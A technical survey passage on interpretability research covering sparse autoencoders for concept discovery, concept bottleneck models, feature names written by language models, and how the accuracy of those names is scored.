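*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes using a sparse autoencoder to generate hypotheses such as "headlines about protests get more clicks". It reports that this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, counts of short phrases or asking a language model directly, and that human raters found them more helpful. Selecting from the original numbers without the autoencoder also gave worse results. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) reports that economists and other social scientists have since taken up the idea.

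The same approach can reveal how AI models differ. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the answers of several chatbots. Grok-4 politely asked for more context far more often than GPT-5 (a difference of 45.6 points), and GPT-OSS-120B used tables more often than a Qwen model (38.1 points). The paper also found that some answers contained garbled characters, which a researcher would probably not have included in a list of concepts such as honesty, politeness and bias.

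Peng, Movva and colleagues mention similar findings about the human judgments used to train chatbots. In one dataset, people tended to prefer toxic answers and to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. The paper also describes work in which a language model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Immediately after that line, features for words rhyming with "it" and for "rabbit" were active, and the next line ended in "rabbit". Researchers then changed these features and confirmed that the model had selected the rhyme before writing the second line.

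### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues conclude from this contrast that sparse autoencoders may be a poor choice for acting on known concepts but are powerful tools for discovering unknown ones. They call a concept "unknown" when the researcher can't say in advance that it answers the question. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not that it makes people click on headlines.

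They give two reasons for the difference. First, an autoencoder's reconstruction can only lose information about the activation, so a probe trained with labels on the original activation should have an advantage. Second, a person can check the results of discovery. A feature for protests that responds to only 70% of the headlines about protests would be a bad detector, but once somebody has read its description, they can label the headlines directly and no longer need the feature. The new labels will show whether protests attract clicks.

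This check is important because there are so many candidates. If a dictionary has 16,384 features and none is related to clicks, about 820 will still pass a test at the usual 5% level. If we then test the 20 strongest on new headlines, about one should pass by chance. So the process still uses labels, but only at the end, when there are 20 concepts to label instead of thousands.

However, the check can show only that a proposed concept doesn't predict clicks, not that the dictionary has missed one that does. Rare features often fail to reappear when training is repeated with another random seed, and the dictionary doesn't indicate which features are missing. Discovery therefore provides much better evidence that a concept matters than that no other concept matters. Certifying that a model has no dangerous concepts requires the second kind of evidence.

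There is also some evidence against a sharp division. Finding flaws in a dataset is a discovery task, since nobody knows the flaw beforehand. Smith and colleagues found that a feature for question marks separated their harmless prompts from their harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They doubt they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. Kantamneni and colleagues also found a feature for punctuation that distinguished human from AI-written text with an AUC of 0.82. The AI texts in that dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space.

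But Kantamneni and colleagues then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation. Researchers can therefore make discoveries with a labelled probe by looking at what activates it. Kantamneni and colleagues grant that an autoencoder has an advantage in theory, because it separates the useful clues into features that people can inspect one by one, while a probe mixes them all into one direction. In practice, they see an advantage in the tools that public platforms already have for describing an autoencoder's features automatically.

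The evidence that autoencoders are useful for discovery is also weaker than the evidence against using them as detectors. The negative results cover hundreds of concepts and compare autoencoders with strong alternatives, while much of the positive evidence consists of individual findings. Movva also worked on both the method for generating hypotheses and the paper that recommends it. Peng, Movva and colleagues don't rule out that autoencoders will be useful for known concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen's results give some support to that caution.

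Even so, the rule seems about right as advice. It also fits the theory better than one might expect, because the successful discoveries relied on more than unlabelled activations. The clicks on headlines, the identity of each chatbot and the quality of chess moves are all labels of a kind. They don't name any concept, but they help choose among the features in a dictionary. The autoencoder then only has to produce a reasonable list of features, which is much easier than finding the one correct set of factors.

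### How much of a labelled dictionary a discovered one contains

One can also compare the two approaches without choosing a task, by checking whether the directions found without labels can express those learned with them. Rocchi and colleagues do this for images. They note that concept bottleneck models and sparse autoencoders both have a set of directions, or dictionary, and use scores that are never negative. A dictionary's concept cone is the set of all activations one can build by adding non-negative amounts of its directions. In a plane, for example, the cone of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the quarter where both coordinates are positive or zero.

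For each direction v in the bottleneck model, they look for amounts α of the autoencoder's directions D that rebuild it as well as possible without using too many:

minimise ‖v − αD‖² + λ × (sum of the amounts), with no amount below zero

The coverage is the total squared length of the rebuilt directions divided by that of the originals. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and λ = 0.2. If the dictionary contains v itself, the penalty reduces the best amount to 0.9, and the coverage is 0.81. If it contains only (1, 0) and (0, 1), the best amounts are 0.5 and 0.7, and the coverage is 0.74. If we replace (0, 1) with (0, −1), only (1, 0) helps rebuild v, and the coverage falls to 0.25.

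Rocchi and colleagues also use R², the share of variance explained, to measure how well a linear formula can predict the bottleneck model's concept scores from the autoencoder's features. A third measure, alignment, is based on how closely individual features resemble individual labelled concepts, in direction and in which pictures activate them. As a check, they repeat all the measurements for an autoencoder with random weights.

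| Network and pictures | Autoencoder | Coverage | R² | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds | Trained | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.083 |
| ResNet-50, birds | Random | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.060 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Trained | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Random | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.101 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | Trained | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.353 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | Random | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.164 |

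Random directions scored much higher than trained ones on coverage, the measure that seems to answer the question most directly. These dictionaries had twice as many directions as the activations had dimensions. A theorem that J. G. Wendel published in 1962 implies that the cone of that many random directions has an even chance of being the entire space, and so of containing every possible concept. Trained directions are less evenly spread, so their cone is narrower. The random autoencoders did worse on the other two measures, and Rocchi and colleagues conclude that all three must be read together.

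The low coverage of the trained dictionaries may also have a less worrying cause. A bottleneck model's directions are weights for reading a concept, while an autoencoder's dictionary contains directions for writing one. In the earlier example, the activation was s(1, 0) + n(1, 1). A perfect dictionary would contain (1, 0) and (1, 1), but the weights that read s are (1, −1), and no positive amounts of the dictionary's directions add up to (1, −1). Even without a penalty, the coverage would be only 0.5, although the features would give s exactly. This may partly explain why the trained autoencoder for DINOv2 had a coverage of 0.01 and still predicted 77% of the variance in the labelled concepts.

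A high R² doesn't mean that the autoencoder has found the concepts either. It could come from a formula that combines hundreds of features, and on the bird pictures even random features reached 0.85. The alignment scores measure more directly whether single features match single concepts, and they are low. But they are averaged over all the autoencoder's features, each compared with the labelled concepts nearest to it, so a feature for something nobody labelled lowers the average. A dictionary could contain an exact match for every labelled concept and still get a low score because it also had features for a thousand unlabelled ones.

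The choice of autoencoder made a large difference. For the ResNet-50 and the bird pictures, the older ReLU design had a coverage of 0.73 and an alignment of 0.108, compared with 0.25 and 0.083 for TopK. Allowing more active features improved coverage and R² but made individual directions less similar to the labelled ones. Rocchi and colleagues recommend a middle setting and a dictionary about twice as large as the activation. They treat the bottleneck model as a partial reference with the biases of the people who chose its vocabulary, so someone with a different list of concepts might well prefer another setting.

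## Concept labels written by language models

Concept labels cost very little when a model writes them. Many recent methods are therefore called "label-free" or even "unsupervised", although their concepts have English names that come from language models or from vision-language models, which learn to match pictures with text. Some methods choose the names first and look for matching directions in a network, while others extract features first and name them afterwards.

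### Names before features

Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn an existing image network into a concept bottleneck model without human concept labels. For each class, they ask the language model GPT-3 for the features most important for recognising it, the things people often see around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, this gave 177 candidate concepts, and five filters then shortened the list.

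| What the filter removes | Concepts left | Examples of removed concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Names of more than 30 characters | 174 | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" |
| Names too similar to a class | 164 | "a cat", "vehicle" |
| Names too similar to another concept | 154 | "the ocean", because of "the sea" |
| Concepts with low CLIP scores on the training pictures | 147 | "legs", "passengers" |
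| Concepts the network's activations can't express well | 142 | "a bed", "a wheel" |

CLIP is a vision-language model trained on pictures with captions. It turns a picture and a text into two lists of numbers, whose inner product is high if they match and is used in place of a human label. The choice of concepts therefore depends heavily on this score. The fourth filter removed "legs" because it scored too low, even though CIFAR-10 contains many pictures of horses, deer and dogs.

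Oikarinen and colleagues then find a direction for each remaining concept, so that the network's scores along it resemble CLIP's. They shift and scale both sets of scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and maximise

sim(q, p) = Σᵢ qᵢ³pᵢ³ / (‖q³‖ ‖p³‖)

where qᵢ is the network's score for picture i, pᵢ is CLIP's, and q³ and p³ are the lists of cubed scores. Cubing makes the strongest examples count most. A picture that scores 2 on both lists adds 64 to the sum, while one that scores 1 on both adds only 1. Finally, they train a classifier that uses about 30 concepts per class.

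The resulting model classified 72.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 76.1% for the original network. On the bird photographs it reached 74.3%, up from 59.6% for an earlier bottleneck that used concepts chosen by experts. But a model can classify birds well even if its score for "red head" doesn't measure red heads.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) directly compares borrowed labels with expert ones. It reports precision, the share of the assigned labels that are correct, and recall, the share of the correct labels that the model assigns. The best model for the bird photographs exceeded 90% on both measures. The best figures were just above 67% for photographs of faces and barely above 30% for Shapes3D, the computer-drawn rooms from the earlier experiments.

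Shapes3D has the simplest concepts of the three, such as the colour of a floor. The paper suggests that the labels are better for concepts that resemble descriptions in the vision-language model's training data. Larger models might do better, but developers of these bottlenecks tend to avoid them because of their cost. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead labels the pictures with an object detector, so each label refers to something visible in a particular part of the picture.

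### Random words in place of concept names

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, tested whether the content of such names matters. Their setup was simpler than a bottleneck model. CLIP compares a picture with a text for each class and picks the class whose text matches best. Other researchers had improved the results by adding descriptions from GPT-3, such as "waffle, which has a round shape", and averaging the scores over several descriptions of each class. Roth and colleagues replaced the descriptions with random words and characters, such as "foot loud" and "jmhj, !J#m". The table gives the average accuracy on eight datasets.

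| Text added to the class name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.34% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of that class | 58.56% |
| The same random selection of GPT-3's descriptions for every class | 58.16% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% |
| Random words and characters, plus a general category such as "food" | 59.47% |
| All of these: random text, category and GPT-3's descriptions | 60.21% |

So the gain from 57.34% to 58.56% is not evidence that CLIP used the round shape to recognise waffles. Averaging over many versions of a text seems to help regardless of their content. Using only the best-matching description for each class lowered the accuracy, though it should have helped if the content mattered. The descriptions still helped a little when combined with the other additions. Adding a general category helped more, partly because it shows whether "boxer" means a dog or an athlete.

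Another reason bottleneck models can do well with meaningless concepts is that the concept scores can keep all the information in the activations. The label-free model for ImageNet computes 4,505 concept scores from 2,048 activation values. Even if the concept directions were random, one could almost certainly recover the activations from the scores, so a classifier free to use all of them would lose nothing. Limiting each class to about 30 concepts makes it harder to use all this information, but the thousand classes use different concepts. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025) found in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* that an average of 4,238 concepts affected the label-free model's scores for a single picture.

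Their own model keeps only the concepts that best match each picture, about 42 per picture for ImageNet. It reached 79.3% accuracy, compared with 80.9% for the original network. As they allowed fewer concepts per picture, accuracy stayed high with the real concepts but fell quickly with random ones. A strict limit therefore makes accuracy better evidence that the concepts carry useful information, though not that their names are right.

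### Features before names

Choosing names first also assumes that the network has learned the concepts on the list. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, reverse the order. They train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations for a large collection of pictures, without using the captions. CLIP represents texts in the same space as pictures, so they can compare a feature's direction d with the direction T(v) that CLIP gives to a word v. The feature's name is the word with the highest cosine similarity to it, out of the 20,000 most common English words:

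name = the word v that maximises cos(d, T(v))

On ImageNet, a classifier using these features was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a classifier trained on the raw activations and 67.5% for a label-free bottleneck built on the same network.

Rao and colleagues also tested whether the names were good enough to guide changes to a classifier. In the training pictures, land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water, so the classifier could rely on the background. When they kept only the features with bird-related names, accuracy for water birds on land rose from 57.5% to 71.3%. When they instead removed those features, accuracy fell to 28.8%.

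People who looked at the pictures that most activated each feature generally found the names more accurate than those given to CLIP's individual neurons. Both the names and the features were better when the feature's direction was close to the word that named it. However, in a small test against scene attributes that people had labelled, the overlap was 18.3%, compared with 22.0% from searching for the attributes by name with CLIP. As in other comparisons, unsupervised discovery had no advantage in finding concepts that people had already listed.

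Schrodi and colleagues' selective model also extracts concepts first, but from an ordinary image classifier whose activations can't be compared directly with words. It shows each concept as a set of image crops, so the concepts need no names. In a user study, people strongly preferred its explanations to those of the label-free model. But crops take longer to take in than a word, and each reader has to decide what they have in common.

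### How descriptions of language-model features are scored

For language models, another language model usually writes the descriptions, based on texts that strongly activate each feature. OpenAI researchers introduced this method in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, and others soon applied it to sparse autoencoders. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, review the main ways to score the results:

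- **Simulation.** A model reads the description and predicts the feature's activation on every token of a new text. The score is the correlation with the real activations.
- **Detection.** A model reads the description and decides which of several texts activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing.** Some tokens in each text carry marks, and the model decides whether the marked tokens fit the description.
- **Steering.** Researchers strengthen the feature and check whether the network's output changes as the description predicts.

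Of the 307,200 neurons in the original study, only about 1,000 had a simulation score of at least 0.8. Feldhus and Kopf note that a score also depends on the model that reads the description, so it is hard to tell whether a high score comes from a good description or from a model that is good at guessing the neuron's activations.

Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a description as a hypothesis that researchers should test on new examples, including ones that nearly fit the description. The first three scores concern only what activates a feature, so they would miss what the neuron that adds the name "John" does.

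### How accurate the descriptions are

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examines fuzzing scores stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. In texts that activated a feature, the software marked only the most active tokens, 1.9 on average, while in other texts it marked 3.6 on average. A simple rule can therefore guess whether a text activated the feature by counting the marks, without using the description.

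For 500 features of GPT-2, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on texts that activate the feature and the accuracy on texts that don't, so guessing gives 0.5.) The rule requires knowing how many marks the inactive texts have. A version without this information still scored higher than the language models on 500 other features, by 0.902 to 0.844.

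When Chen made the numbers of marks match, the counting rule fell to chance, but the accuracy of one of the two scoring models hardly changed, so the language models had not necessarily been counting marks. Still, the original test couldn't have shown whether the descriptions were any good. Chen doesn't find that published rankings of dictionaries are wrong, although *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that the choice of texts, describing model and wording affects scores more than the design of the autoencoder does.

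Chen then ran a cleaner simulation test on 49 features, using passages of ordinary web text cut at random points. When a commercial model was given each feature's own description, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations. When the descriptions were shuffled between features, the correlation was 0.013. For a small open model, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. The descriptions therefore contain real information about the features, but not much, since a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variance.

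Results for images are similar. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 describe autoencoder features for artificial faces, tissue samples and satellite pictures, then use each description to predict which new pictures activated the feature. Even with the best settings, the F1 score was between 67% and 71%, compared with 50% for guessing.

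They also repeated the test with directions they had trained on known facial attributes. GPT-4.1's descriptions of these directions scored 85.2%, close to the 88.2% for the attributes' true names. The model can evidently find the right name when a direction corresponds to a concept that has one, so much of the shortfall for autoencoder features may come from the features rather than from GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 also judged its own descriptions, and it might interpret an odd phrase differently from another reader.

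The label also depends on which examples the model is shown. One tissue feature seemed to represent weak staining, but the pictures that activated it most were empty slides. A model shown only those pictures would probably have labeled the feature "empty slide".

### Features without a short name

A correct description can still fail to identify a feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features with names that experts had written. There were only 235 different names, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. McCann measures how much a name reveals about which feature it belongs to:

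I = log₂ N − Σₐ (nₐ/N) log₂ nₐ

Here N is the number of features and nₐ is the number with name a. If every name were unique, the second term would be zero and the names would provide all of the log₂ 722 = 9.50 bits needed to pick out one feature. They actually provide 6.65 bits. The missing 2.85 bits leave a reader who knows the name with the equivalent of about seven features to choose from.

The sample exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it contains many features related to grammar and covers several layers of two models. Knowing the model and layer would narrow the choice. But the experts' notes show that the names left out details. Some "plural nouns" features responded mainly in algebra or scientific writing, and others predicted words such as "are".

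Detection scores can't show this, because "plural nouns" may predict the activity of all 101 features quite well. McCann proposes testing a description on texts that activate its feature but not a similar one, and on texts that activate only the similar one. A description that fits both features equally well would do no better than chance.

When the vocabulary lacks a suitable word, a method that always picks the nearest word gives the feature a wrong name. Rao and colleagues' method named two features "bridges". After they added more precise terms to the vocabulary, the names became "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge". When they removed "bridge" instead, the names became "Prague" and "Lisbon", two cities with well-known bridges of those kinds. Someone reading only these names would think the network recognised cities. Low similarity to the nearest word is a sign that the name may be wrong,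 but it could mean either that the vocabulary lacks the right word or that the feature has no clear meaning.

Asking for a free-form description doesn't fully solve the problem. Schrodi and colleagues found many of GPT-4o's descriptions poor, especially for abstract and non-object concepts, and had to correct some by hand. Feldhus and Kopf suspect that models that write descriptions may favour simple categories, such as city names, over relations, such as subject-verb agreement.

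Other methods discard concepts that are hard to name. Oikarinen and colleagues use a length filter that deletes them before extraction begins, and they acknowledge that their model lacks some fine patterns that distinguish species of snake. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model to grade features and their descriptions, with instructions to be wary of vague descriptions such as "things" or "context words". This prevents empty names, but a feature whose precise role is hard to put into words may also get a low grade.

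*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and lets a language model influence which concepts a text classifier learns. The language model summarises a concept from examples and then highlights the words in new texts that fit its summary. Training penalises the difference between these highlights and the words the classifier associates with the concept. If the language model finds no meaning in a concept, training pushes the concept's activity towards zero.

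Restricting the classifier to describable concepts did not make it less accurate than an ordinary one on any of the seven tasks tested. But those tasks included film, beer and hotel reviews, which people already have plenty of words for. If a chess program uses ideas that no player has named, the same restriction could remove the ideas researchers hoped to learn.

### Whether borrowed labels count as supervision

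The label-free bottleneck mostly just replaces human annotators with CLIP, which gives each picture a target score for every concept. Training then fits the network's directions to those scores, just as it would to human labels. The case for calling these methods unsupervised is that nobody annotates the data at hand, but *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) calls this training "weak supervision", which seems right.

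Rao and colleagues' method has a better claim to being unsupervised, because it chooses the features without using their names. A different vocabulary would rename the features without changing their directions. But the features come from CLIP, which learned from captions to represent what people mention about pictures. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) avoids CLIP and annotated pictures, but starts from a trained classifier and uses its class names.

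Although CLIP's score depends only on the picture, it adds a way to choose among the possible descriptions of unlabelled data. A score for "large spot" that rises with size alone would favour size and brightness over the mixtures in the impossibility proof, as a human label would.

Labels from a naming model carry its errors as well as its knowledge. If CLIP's score for "large spot" also rises with brightness, the direction learned from it will partly track brightness, as it did when a person collecting large spots tended to choose bright ones. Scoring more pictures with CLIP would only make the estimate of this wrong direction more precise. Research groups that rely on CLIP may make the same mistakes, so agreement between their models is weaker evidence than it looks.

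In specialised fields, researchers can get labels from a model trained on data from the field. For a dataset about collapsed lungs, *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) used GPT-4o to suggest concepts and a version of CLIP trained on medical images to label the pictures. The labels still depend on human work, but it was done earlier, by the people who prepared the medical training data.

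A few expert labels can correct some of the errors. *Concepts Worth Having* uses a vision-language model to judge which pictures are similar, then spreads expert labels from a small part of the dataset to the rest. This method predicted concepts substantially more accurately than bottlenecks that took all their labels from such a model, and more expert labels improved its accuracy further. Oikarinen and colleagues themselves recommend the older, supervised bottlenecks for medical datasets that already have concept labels.
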